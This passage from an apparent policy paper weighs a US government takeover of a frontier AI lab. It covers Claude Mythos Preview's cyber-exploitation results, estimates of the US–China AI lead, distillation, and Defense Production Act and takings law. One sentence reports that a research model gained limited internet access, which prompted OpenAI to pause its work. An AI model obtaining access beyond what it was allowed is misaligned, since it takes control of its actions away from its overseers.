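The most concrete evidence in the paper is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Engineers without security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack in the morning. The researchers also gave it flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed in a newer version. Mythos turned these flaws into working attacks 181 times, whereas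 Anthropic's previous model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview separately and found it a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps, according to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level challenges and completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Nobody was defending or monitoring that network, so the result is better evidence about neglected systems than about well-guarded ones.

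Anthropic asks readers to imagine that a Chinese lab had built Mythos first. Beijing would then have had the first chance to look for holes in American infrastructure. The example fairly illustrates the value of being first, and it doesn't assume superintelligence. Carlini and colleagues also say they didn't train the model specifically for this work, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. A government that wants the best cyber tools therefore has to take an interest in the general models that companies sell to everyone, and can't simply commission a separate military product.

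How long the advantage lasts is harder to say. Anthropic argues that the abilities that make such models dangerous also make them good at finding and repairing flaws, and Firefox's developers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, after a transition that may be rough. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, described one reason for this to the commission in April 2026, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*. Attackers can examine a repair to learn what was broken, then target everyone who hasn't installed it yet. An American lead in finding flaws could therefore help China break into systems that haven't been repaired. Lohn was worried about AI-assisted Chinese intrusion but called the risk "more hypothetical than realized" so far.

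### Doubts about the race

Lohn also thinks that the two countries are competing for different things. American companies put having the most capable model above almost everything else, while Chinese companies want the widest reach and give away models that are good enough for many jobs. Some large American firms use these models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic. China blocks American AI services, and by late April 2026 it had bought none of the chips that the US government had recently cleared for sale. Lohn warns Americans not to assume that China shares their fixation on having the most capable models.

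Anthropic partly agrees. It calls model intelligence the most important of four fronts, the others being use at home, distribution abroad and political stability, but accepts that a country could make up for weaker models by using them more widely. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, although they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research.

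If the benefits of AI depend on thousands of companies, hospitals and military units learning to use it, a takeover would give the government an excellent model but would not by itself deliver those benefits. The fast version of Aschenbrenner's argument avoids this objection only if AI can do the decisive work inside a data centre, before anyone else has to change how they operate. Foreign customers might also be warier of a model that belonged to the Pentagon.

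*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. This idea rests on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the lead makes the country safer on balance. Abiri rejects all three. To show that leads don't last, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. His evidence that rules don't slow companies much is weaker, because much of the research concerns environmental regulation, where innovation may work quite differently.

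Abiri shows that companies find the argument useful. In 2025 OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States, and in the same submission asked for a voluntary partnership and objected to a patchwork of state laws. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says the industry has used competition with China since the mid-2010s to oppose regulation, including a federal privacy law and, in 2022, a package of antitrust bills. It argues that companies now also use this competition to win subsidies and political patronage. The phone calls that persuaded Trump to drop a 90-day review of new models in May 2026 closely fit this pattern.

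Officials therefore hear the case for AI leadership mostly from people who profit from it, though it may still be true. Making that case is also risky for a lab. Telling the government that a company's product will decide the country's survival may persuade it to leave the company alone now, but it also gives the government a reason to take the company over later. AI Now already sees the Trump administration expecting more from the industry in return for its support, especially in defence work.

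Other critics think that talk of a decisive weapon helps cause the race it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his story is presented as a neutral forecast but isn't one, and that it makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* explains how. If each government believes that the first to reach AGI wins permanently, each will feel it has to act when the other seems close, and neither can be sure how close the other is. Beijing might then consider attacking data centres or acting against Taiwan, the source of the most advanced chips, when it otherwise wouldn't. Meanwhile, the two countries fail to agree on safety measures that both need.

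Aschenbrenner answers that a safety treaty is fanciful because either side could gain too much by breaking out of it. He may be right about a treaty that limits capability at the last moment, but that is the hardest agreement to reach, and the critics' point also applies to much easier ones, such as sharing methods for testing models. The criticism applies especially to a takeover, because seizing a lab on national security grounds would clearly signal to Beijing that the US government regarded AI as a weapon.

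### From leadership to ownership

Even if the critics are wrong and the United States has to stay ahead, it doesn't follow that the state must own the labs. Every tank and missile factory depends on electricity, as *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out, yet private companies developed it and still supply most of it. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing, where the government is an important customer but often not the largest.

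Aschenbrenner thinks nuclear weapons are a better comparison. Private firms make parts for them but may never possess a finished one. The B-29 bomber, an example from his own essay, fits his argument less well. It cost more than the Manhattan Project, but Boeing, which built it, remained a private company and later used what it had learned to build airliners. Military importance led to state ownership of nuclear weapons but to a contract for the B-29.

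AI's importance raises both the value of a takeover (T) and the value of leaving a lab alone (N), so it isn't enough by itself to meet the test T > N. A takeover is justified only if there is a problem specific to private ownership. The problems usually cited are that the owners would refuse vital uses, leak secrets or misuse their power.

Some evidence supports the premise that a lab might refuse the government, since Anthropic turned down two uses that the Pentagon wanted to keep open. But to justify a takeover on that basis, the government would need to show that a use was vital, that no other lab could supply a model nearly as good for it, and that an order covering that one use wouldn't be enough. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that officials might achieve something close to nationalisation without owning any shares, by compelling companies to accept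 contracts and controlling the supply of computing power.

Leaks are central to Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, and he says that security alone is in some sense enough to require one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. If so, the US lead is smaller than it looks, and private ownership is wasting it. A company probably can't hold off a determined intelligence service alone, but it could accept vetting, guards and help from American intelligence while remaining private, as defence contractors do. Lohn wants binding security standards for AI developers, and wants Congress to make them prove they can protect their technology before they receive public support.

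State ownership does not guarantee secrecy either. Lohn's list of major data thefts includes the US government's personnel records. Distillation works through the ordinary service that paying customers use, so the government could stop it completely only by withdrawing the service. The lab would then lose its revenue, and the country would lose much of the benefit of widespread use.

Regulation answers the premise about power least well. Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive in charge of superintelligence to one with a private nuclear arsenal, and thinks such an executive might be able to overthrow the government. He trusts the courts, the Constitution and the armed forces' refusal to obey illegal orders more than any company's board. But he warns that a dictator with perfectly obedient AI police and soldiers would never have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. Some of the restraints he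 trusts depend on people who can refuse, and AI could replace many of those people in the United States as well as in China. He suggests that Congress should be involved and that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders. Those safeguards would matter a great deal, because after a takeover the danger would come from whoever controlled the project instead of from the company.

Even if all three premises are true, a takeover could still be a mistake, because the state also has to run the lab well enough to keep it ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks a government project is inevitable, but he isn't confident it would be competent. With a lead of only a few months, a badly managed transfer could use up the advantage the government had stepped in to protect.

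## How large the American lead is and what disruption would cost

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from about three to nine months. They differed because people compared different models, tested different skills and counted from different dates.

### Measuring the lead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on a general performance index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The first publicly released closed model to reach its score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. This is a fair guide to the gap between the US and China because most leading Chinese labs publish the weights of their best models (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

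The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by one day each day because nobody released a better open-weight model. New models come out intermittently, so any estimate of the gap depends on its date. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

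Raschka measured how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two gaps are equal only if both sides move at the same speed, and they may not. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If Chinese labs were working at Anthropic's earlier pace, they would need six months to make the progress that Anthropic made in three.

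The size of the gap also depends on the test. In October 2026, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which particularly interests the government, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings. On Epoch AI's general index, they have trailed closed models by an average of only four months since January. Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months in Epoch AI's data, with a range of four to 14.

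Official testers have also disagreed about a single model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the same model performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Such disagreements may arise partly because developers can train on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

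These figures all leave out unreleased models. American labs often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article therefore adds two months to Epoch's average of seven. The two months are a personal estimate, but American labs do hold models back. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

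The lead in released models matters most to companies choosing between American and Chinese products. The lead in unreleased models matters more for defence and intelligence work, because agencies can get early access to a model, as the National Security Agency reportedly did with Mythos. A takeover would put both leads at risk. Chinese models can be dangerous even when they are seven months behind. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

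### Chips, copying and theft

The United States is ahead mainly because it has more chips. Its top labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese labs, even counting what those labs rent abroad. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese labs reduce that lead by about 6.5 months by distilling American models. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch measures.

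A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the rented machines by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which suggests that the gap could widen to nine months. IFP's figures allow a rough check. If 16 times the computing is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three, so Chinese labs that lost half their computing would eventually fall about three months further behind. That assumes they couldn't replace the lost machines, but DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei's chips.

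Better methods narrow the lead because they let a lab reach an old level of performance with less computing. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that the computing needed to match a given model falls quickly, with an expected drop of perhaps 20-fold over the next year. At that rate, a lab with a sixteenth of the computing could match today's best model in about 11 months. Followers can also learn methods from other labs. Epoch AI describes know-how spreading through gossip, job changes and attempts to reconstruct a rival's work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

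Distillation is faster still, because the follower skips much of the expensive trial and error. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. China denies that its companies extract capabilities from American models. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

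American labs have started to make copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data, but it expects them to find ways round the new defences. Coding will be especially difficult to protect, because a model that edits files on a customer's computer has to show what it is doing, and a Chinese lab can check the results by running tests.

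AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his AI staff that copying Claude through distillation would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. If that is right, a disruption that stopped every American lab would also leave Chinese labs with less to copy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when it comes to pushing the frontier forward.

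Theft could erase the lead much faster. A Chinese lab that stole the weights of the best American model would have an equally good model as soon as it could run them, although it would still need the chips and know-how to build the next one. Chinese labs usually need months to gain ground through distillation or new methods, which a slow transfer of control would give them, but a careless transfer could expose the weights in a day. A takeover that gave hundreds of new people access to a lab's systems might therefore shrink the lead by more than the takeover's length suggests.

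### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work, which gives a little evidence about the effects of interruptions. In August 2026 it paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, for two weeks, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its competitors carried on, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the second pause. Raschka measures the American lead using the best public model from any company, so one lab's pause would reduce the lead on that measure only if no other American lab was level or ahead.

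Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in an industry where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

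The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have much less effect than that suggests. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic didn't stop its research. While a pretraining run is on hold, researchers can test ideas on small models, improve the models they already have and prepare better data. The postponed run starts with better methods than it would have had in November, which recovers some of the lost time. In this forecast, progress also depends heavily on AI systems speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's existing models can keep doing that during the delay.

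Lifland forecasts much larger effects from making labs wait before they use each new model for research. If a lab kept to a 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These rules slow the research itself, and do so again with every new model. The figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, so they are better evidence about which kinds of delay matter than about the exact length of the delays.

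Outsiders also can't easily verify the six-week delay. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows the original date, and that it had already told investors in October of a delay of more than a month. Even so, the delay's stated purpose shows how slowing down can protect a lead. Suppose theft of the weights would wipe out a seven-month lead. A delay that really shortened the lead by six weeks would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of theft by about 20 percentage points. If it shortened the lead by only two or three days, a cut of about one point would be enough.

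A hostile seizure would probably set a lab back much more per week of disruption than Anthropic's delay did. Anthropic chose which work to postpone, kept its staff and knew roughly when it would start again. Officials taking over a lab might lock researchers out while checking who could be trusted, and a court might order everyone to stop halfway through. If all research stopped for six weeks, the lab would lose about six weeks of progress, roughly 17 times the effect that Lifland reports, and more if important researchers resigned. But a takeover that replaced the directors and left everyone at work might slow research little more than the voluntary delay did.

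### Three, six and twelve months

How far a long disruption sets the United States back depends largely on how many American labs it affects. If only the leading lab stops, the country loses at most that lab's lead over the second American lab. If every American lab stops, China gains on the United States for as long as the disruption lasts.

The table shows how much of an American lead of three or seven months would remain after a disruption, measured in months of normal progress. A negative number means that China is ahead. The figures assume that a disrupted lab makes no progress and never recovers the lost time, that the second-best American lab is two months behind the leader, and that Chinese labs advance at the normal American pace. The figures in brackets assume instead that Chinese labs advance at half that pace, because they have no new American models to copy.

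| Disruption | Leading lab only, lead of 3 | Leading lab only, lead of 7 | All labs, lead of 3 | All labs, lead of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 5 | 0 (1.5) | 4 (5.5) |
| 6 months | 1 | 5 | −3 (0) | 1 (4) |
| 12 months | 1 | 5 | −9 (−3) | −5 (1) |

Stopping the leading lab shortens the country's lead by two months, however long the lab stays closed. The second-placed lab could close for a year without reducing the lead. Other American labs could hire the closed lab's researchers and perhaps rent its computers, which would reduce the two-month loss.

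Stopping the whole industry is far more dangerous. If the American lead is three months, a three-month stop would let China catch up, provided its labs kept up their pace. The half-speed figures are probably too optimistic for the early part of a stop, because Chinese labs that are seven months behind could keep copying existing American models for some time. ChinaTalk argues that deliberate limits on American labs would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, but that argument is about a slowdown and is much less reassuring about a complete stop.

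The one-lab figures hold only if the seizure doesn't frighten anyone else. If investors held back, researchers at other companies worried that they were next, and all the other American labs worked at three-quarters speed for a year, the country would lose five months instead of two. A seven-month American lead would shrink to two months, and a three-month lead would become a two-month Chinese lead.

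These results change the calculation of whether a threat is credible. The takeover formula subtracts a security loss for every month of disruption (m), but that loss should depend on how many months the country loses. In the damaging seizure, m was 6 and the takeover was worth 2 to the government, against 20 for leaving the lab alone. If other American labs carry on and the country loses only two months, the takeover is worth 14. That is still less than 20, but stronger rivalry with China now makes the threat more credible instead of less. If the rivalry tripled the stakes, the takeover would be worth 62 and leaving the lab alone 60.

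But strong competitors also make control of the leading lab less valuable, because the government can often buy what it needs from another company whose model is only two months behind. In the same example, lowering that value from 100 to 80 would be enough for stronger rivalry to weaken the case for a takeover again. The security argument for seizing one lab is therefore strongest when that lab is far ahead of its American rivals, which is also when disrupting it would do the most damage.

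The table gives each month equal weight, but officials may not. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. Someone who thinks no lead is large enough will see even a two-month loss as serious, and may also be the least willing to let a private company refuse the government its best model.

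## What the law allows the government to seize

No current statute gives the president a clear power to take over an AI company. Officials would have to build a case from laws that Congress wrote for steel, ammunition and railways, and a court might reject it. In the formula for a credible threat, p is the chance that a seizure stands, so the law directly affects whether a lab should believe the threat. The government's legal power also varies by asset. It has firm authority to put its computing orders ahead of other customers', a contestable claim to obtain a model on the government's terms, and almost no power over researchers.

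### The Defense Production Act

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth based his threat against Anthropic on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, early in the Korean War, and Title II let the president requisition property. That title expired in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors federal spending. None of the three remaining titles lets the government take a company from its owners.

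Title I contains the powers to compel companies, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, divides into two kinds. The first is the priority order, which puts the government ahead of other customers for something the company already sells. Defence agencies use these orders routinely, including for software. The second kind is much broader and lets the president make a company accept a contract, or allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks defence requires. Officials used allocation in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, but they have rarely used it since. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, though its executives may worry more about prison.

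To control the general distribution of a material to civilians, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A model is harder to call scarce than copper, because a lab can offer it to another customer as long as it has the computers. But computing is scarce. The legally safest use of Title I against the AI industry may therefore be a priority order to a cloud company, because cloud companies already rent out computers. Such an order could leave a lab short of computing even if it isn't addressed to the lab.

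Under Title III the government pays companies instead of compelling them. It can lend money, guarantee loans, buy goods and promise future purchases. President Trump has used this title to support petroleum production and refining, and waived some of the usual statutory requirements, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Title III could help to pay for data centres, but the government couldn't use it to buy an unwilling lab, and the sums involved are small compared with a frontier lab's value. The Congressional Research Service reports that purchases and subsidies above $50 million normally need an act of Congress, and that the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for all its work under the Act in fiscal 2027. That is about 2% of the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was targeting before it sold shares to the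 public.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets officials demand information, and President Biden used this power for the reporting rules in his 2023 order on AI. Trump repealed the order, but the precedent makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. Title VII also allows companies to make voluntary agreements with the government. The administration invoked this provision in June 2026 so that weapons makers could work together on production bottlenecks, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Willing labs could presumably use it to plan joint security measures.

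### Two demands on Anthropic

Hegseth wanted Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that this could mean supplying Anthropic's existing model, Claude, without the contract terms that forbid its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, or retraining Claude so that it no longer refuses such work.

The reach of the Defense Production Act depends largely on whether it can make a company supply something it doesn't already make. Some federal agencies think it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, argued for using the Act to govern AI in CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, but he thinks Congress would have clearly granted the power to compel new products if it had meant to. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support the narrower view, since they let a company refuse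 an order for an item it doesn't supply unless the department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court is also sceptical of officials who find vast powers in ambiguous wording, and it recently used this principle, known as the major questions doctrine, to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

If the Pentagon only wanted to drop the contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying the same product, since the weights and capabilities would be identical. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service, and that no customer can buy Claude without them. The regulations let a company turn away a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. But the allocation power expressly covers conditions, and Rozenshtein thinks its breadth arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to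 AI, thinks neither side is certain to win.

Retraining would be legally harder to compel because a retrained Claude looks much more like a new product. Anthropic's engineers would have to create something the company has chosen not to make. The government's best response is that the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge refused, saying that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give. The Pentagon would have a better case than the FBI did, because the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, while the Act expressly grants powers of compulsion.

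No government has previously used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considers unsafe, according to Joel Dodge, an industrial-policy lawyer interviewed in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

An order to hand over the weights would raise a harder version of the same question. Anthropic sells the use of Claude, not copies of it, so the company could argue that the weights are a product it doesn't supply to anyone. The government could argue that they are existing "materials" that the president may allocate. If the Pentagon had the weights, it could retrain the model without forcing Anthropic's engineers to do it, which would remove the strongest objection to retraining. No court has ruled on whether the allocation power covers model weights.

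Rozenshtein expects a lab to obey under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. But the legal uncertainty may still be useful to the government. Baker has noted that the possibility of using a power is sometimes enough to get results through consultation. Hegseth's threat didn't work that way. By the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped it and turned to the supply-chain designation, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that in September Trump again cited the Act as a source of power over dangerous AI, although experts warned that nobody had tested such laws on frontier models.

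### An expiry date in December

The Act's main powers will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, one of them in October and November 2025. Congress ended that lapse with an extension to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A defence law then moved the date to 30 September, according to the report's 2026 update. A stopgap funding package, which included the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), set the December date. The Senate passed the package by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and it became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

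Wider arguments about defence are holding up a longer renewal. In July the House narrowly passed an annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that the Senate's version had not reached the floor by late October. In early December the two chambers still hadn't agreed on spending totals, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Congress seems more likely to pass another short extension than to deliberately let the Act expire, but it has let the Act lapse by accident before.

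A separate House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031 and narrow Title I. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The bill would let the president use the priority powers only in a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public-health emergency. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and do so often. The bill text published by the U.S. Congress also limits control over the general distribution of a material to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days. House members filed an amendment to the defence bill with the same limit, according to the House Rules Committee (2026).

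The dispute with Anthropic has put bipartisan support for the Act at risk. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it as a weapon against American companies would destroy that support and weaken the country against China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). In March Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. A House committee rejected it 25 to 16 along party lines, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). French Hill, the Republican chairman, opposed the amendment, saying that the Act was for managing scarcity and that he didn't want to undercut all government authority. Democrats take control of both houses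 in January, so a short extension of the Act would let them write the next version.

Some powers would remain if the Defense Production Act lapsed. Congress exempted a few sections from the expiry date, including those on voluntary agreements and on shielding companies from liability when they obey orders. Two older laws also let the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a military order. The 1916 law applies in war or when war is imminent. The 1948 law doesn't require a war, but it covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme. A general-purpose model that a lab rents out over the internet fits that wording badly.

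### Steel mills and presidential power

The leading case on seizures by a president is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952 the steelworkers' union was about to strike, and President Truman feared that the armed forces in Korea would run short of weapons. He ordered Charles Sawyer, his commerce secretary, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents kept running the mills, now as managers for the government. The companies sued immediately. A district judge ruled against Truman after three weeks, and the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure.

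Truman didn't rely on a statute. The Defense Production Act still contained Title II at the time, but the government's lawyers called its requisition procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the court held that the president had made law, which only Congress may do. Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

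- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- If the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him alone.

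Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category, because Congress had already laid down other ways for the government to take property.

An order to supply Claude under Title I would probably start in the most favourable category, and the dispute would be over how much Congress had authorised. Seizing the whole company would be far harder to defend. Congress once gave the president a general power to requisition property, but let it expire in 1953 and kept narrower laws about plants. A court could easily conclude that Congress had left no room for a broader power. The government would answer that Congress has never considered AI labs, and that letting the general power expire doesn't forbid seizing one in 2026.

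An emergency might persuade some judges to allow a seizure. Three justices would have let Truman keep the steel mills, and courts usually defer more to the president on military matters than on trade. But Truman lost even though the country was at war in Korea, and the recent tariff decision suggests that the present court also reads emergency powers narrowly.

### Paying for a trillion-dollar company

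The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation for a lawful seizure but doesn't forbid the seizure itself. Compensation is normally the property's market value on the day of the taking. Owners usually claim it afterwards in the Court of Federal Claims, so they can't block an authorised seizure simply because they haven't been paid yet.

The Takings Clause covers intangible property as well as buildings and machines. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the clause, and a lab's weights and training code presumably qualify. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, and the Court held that the owners were also entitled to payment for the value of their customer routes. Anthropic's shareholders would cite both cases to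 seek payment for the full value of the business.

Compensation of $1.4 trillion would exceed the $1.15 trillion in the House defence bill for 2027. A standing federal fund pays many court judgments without a new vote in Congress, so a president could in principle incur the debt before Congress had agreed to it. The government would own the lab and could sell it later, so the final cost might be modest if the lab kept its value. If the lab lost half its value because researchers left, taxpayers would lose about $700 billion. In the formula, compensation is part of K, but its final cost depends heavily on k, the share of the lab's capability that survives.

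The government could pay much less by taking less than the whole company. One way might be to take only the controlling shares, as Porcaro suggests, though it is doubtful that would work. Another might be to copy the weights, because courts measure compensation by what the owner loses, not by what the government gains, and a lab that still had its weights could keep serving its customers. Shareholders would argue that even one copy outside the company's control makes the business less valuable, especially if somebody steals that copy.

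### Speech and staff

Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question. If a lab's training choices are editorial, making it remove a model's refusals would compel it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and arranging content by algorithm can sometimes be protected expression, but several justices questioned how broadly that protection applies. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled. The argument would be much weaker if the government had lawfully bought the lab, since the government could then decide how to train its own models.

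The law is clearest about staff. The government can't lawfully make a researcher design the next model. Title I of the Defense Production Act expressly excludes contracts of employment from its priority powers, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. American courts don't order people to keep working for an employer they want to leave, although they can stop them from taking trade secrets to the next one. In 1946 Truman asked Congress for power to draft railway strikers into the Army, which would have forced them to work. The House agreed, but the Senate refused. The government could still try to keep researchers by offering money, clearances or interesting work, or by threatening to withhold security clearances from those who left.

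### What Congress could add

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which mentions "potential nationalization" among the options for overseeing very advanced AI. The bill would have the Department of Energy study the idea but would not give any official the power to seize a lab. The department would test advanced systems and send Congress a plan with proposals for licensing, for monitoring AI hardware and for dealing with "scenarios of imminent concern", according to the text from her office. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

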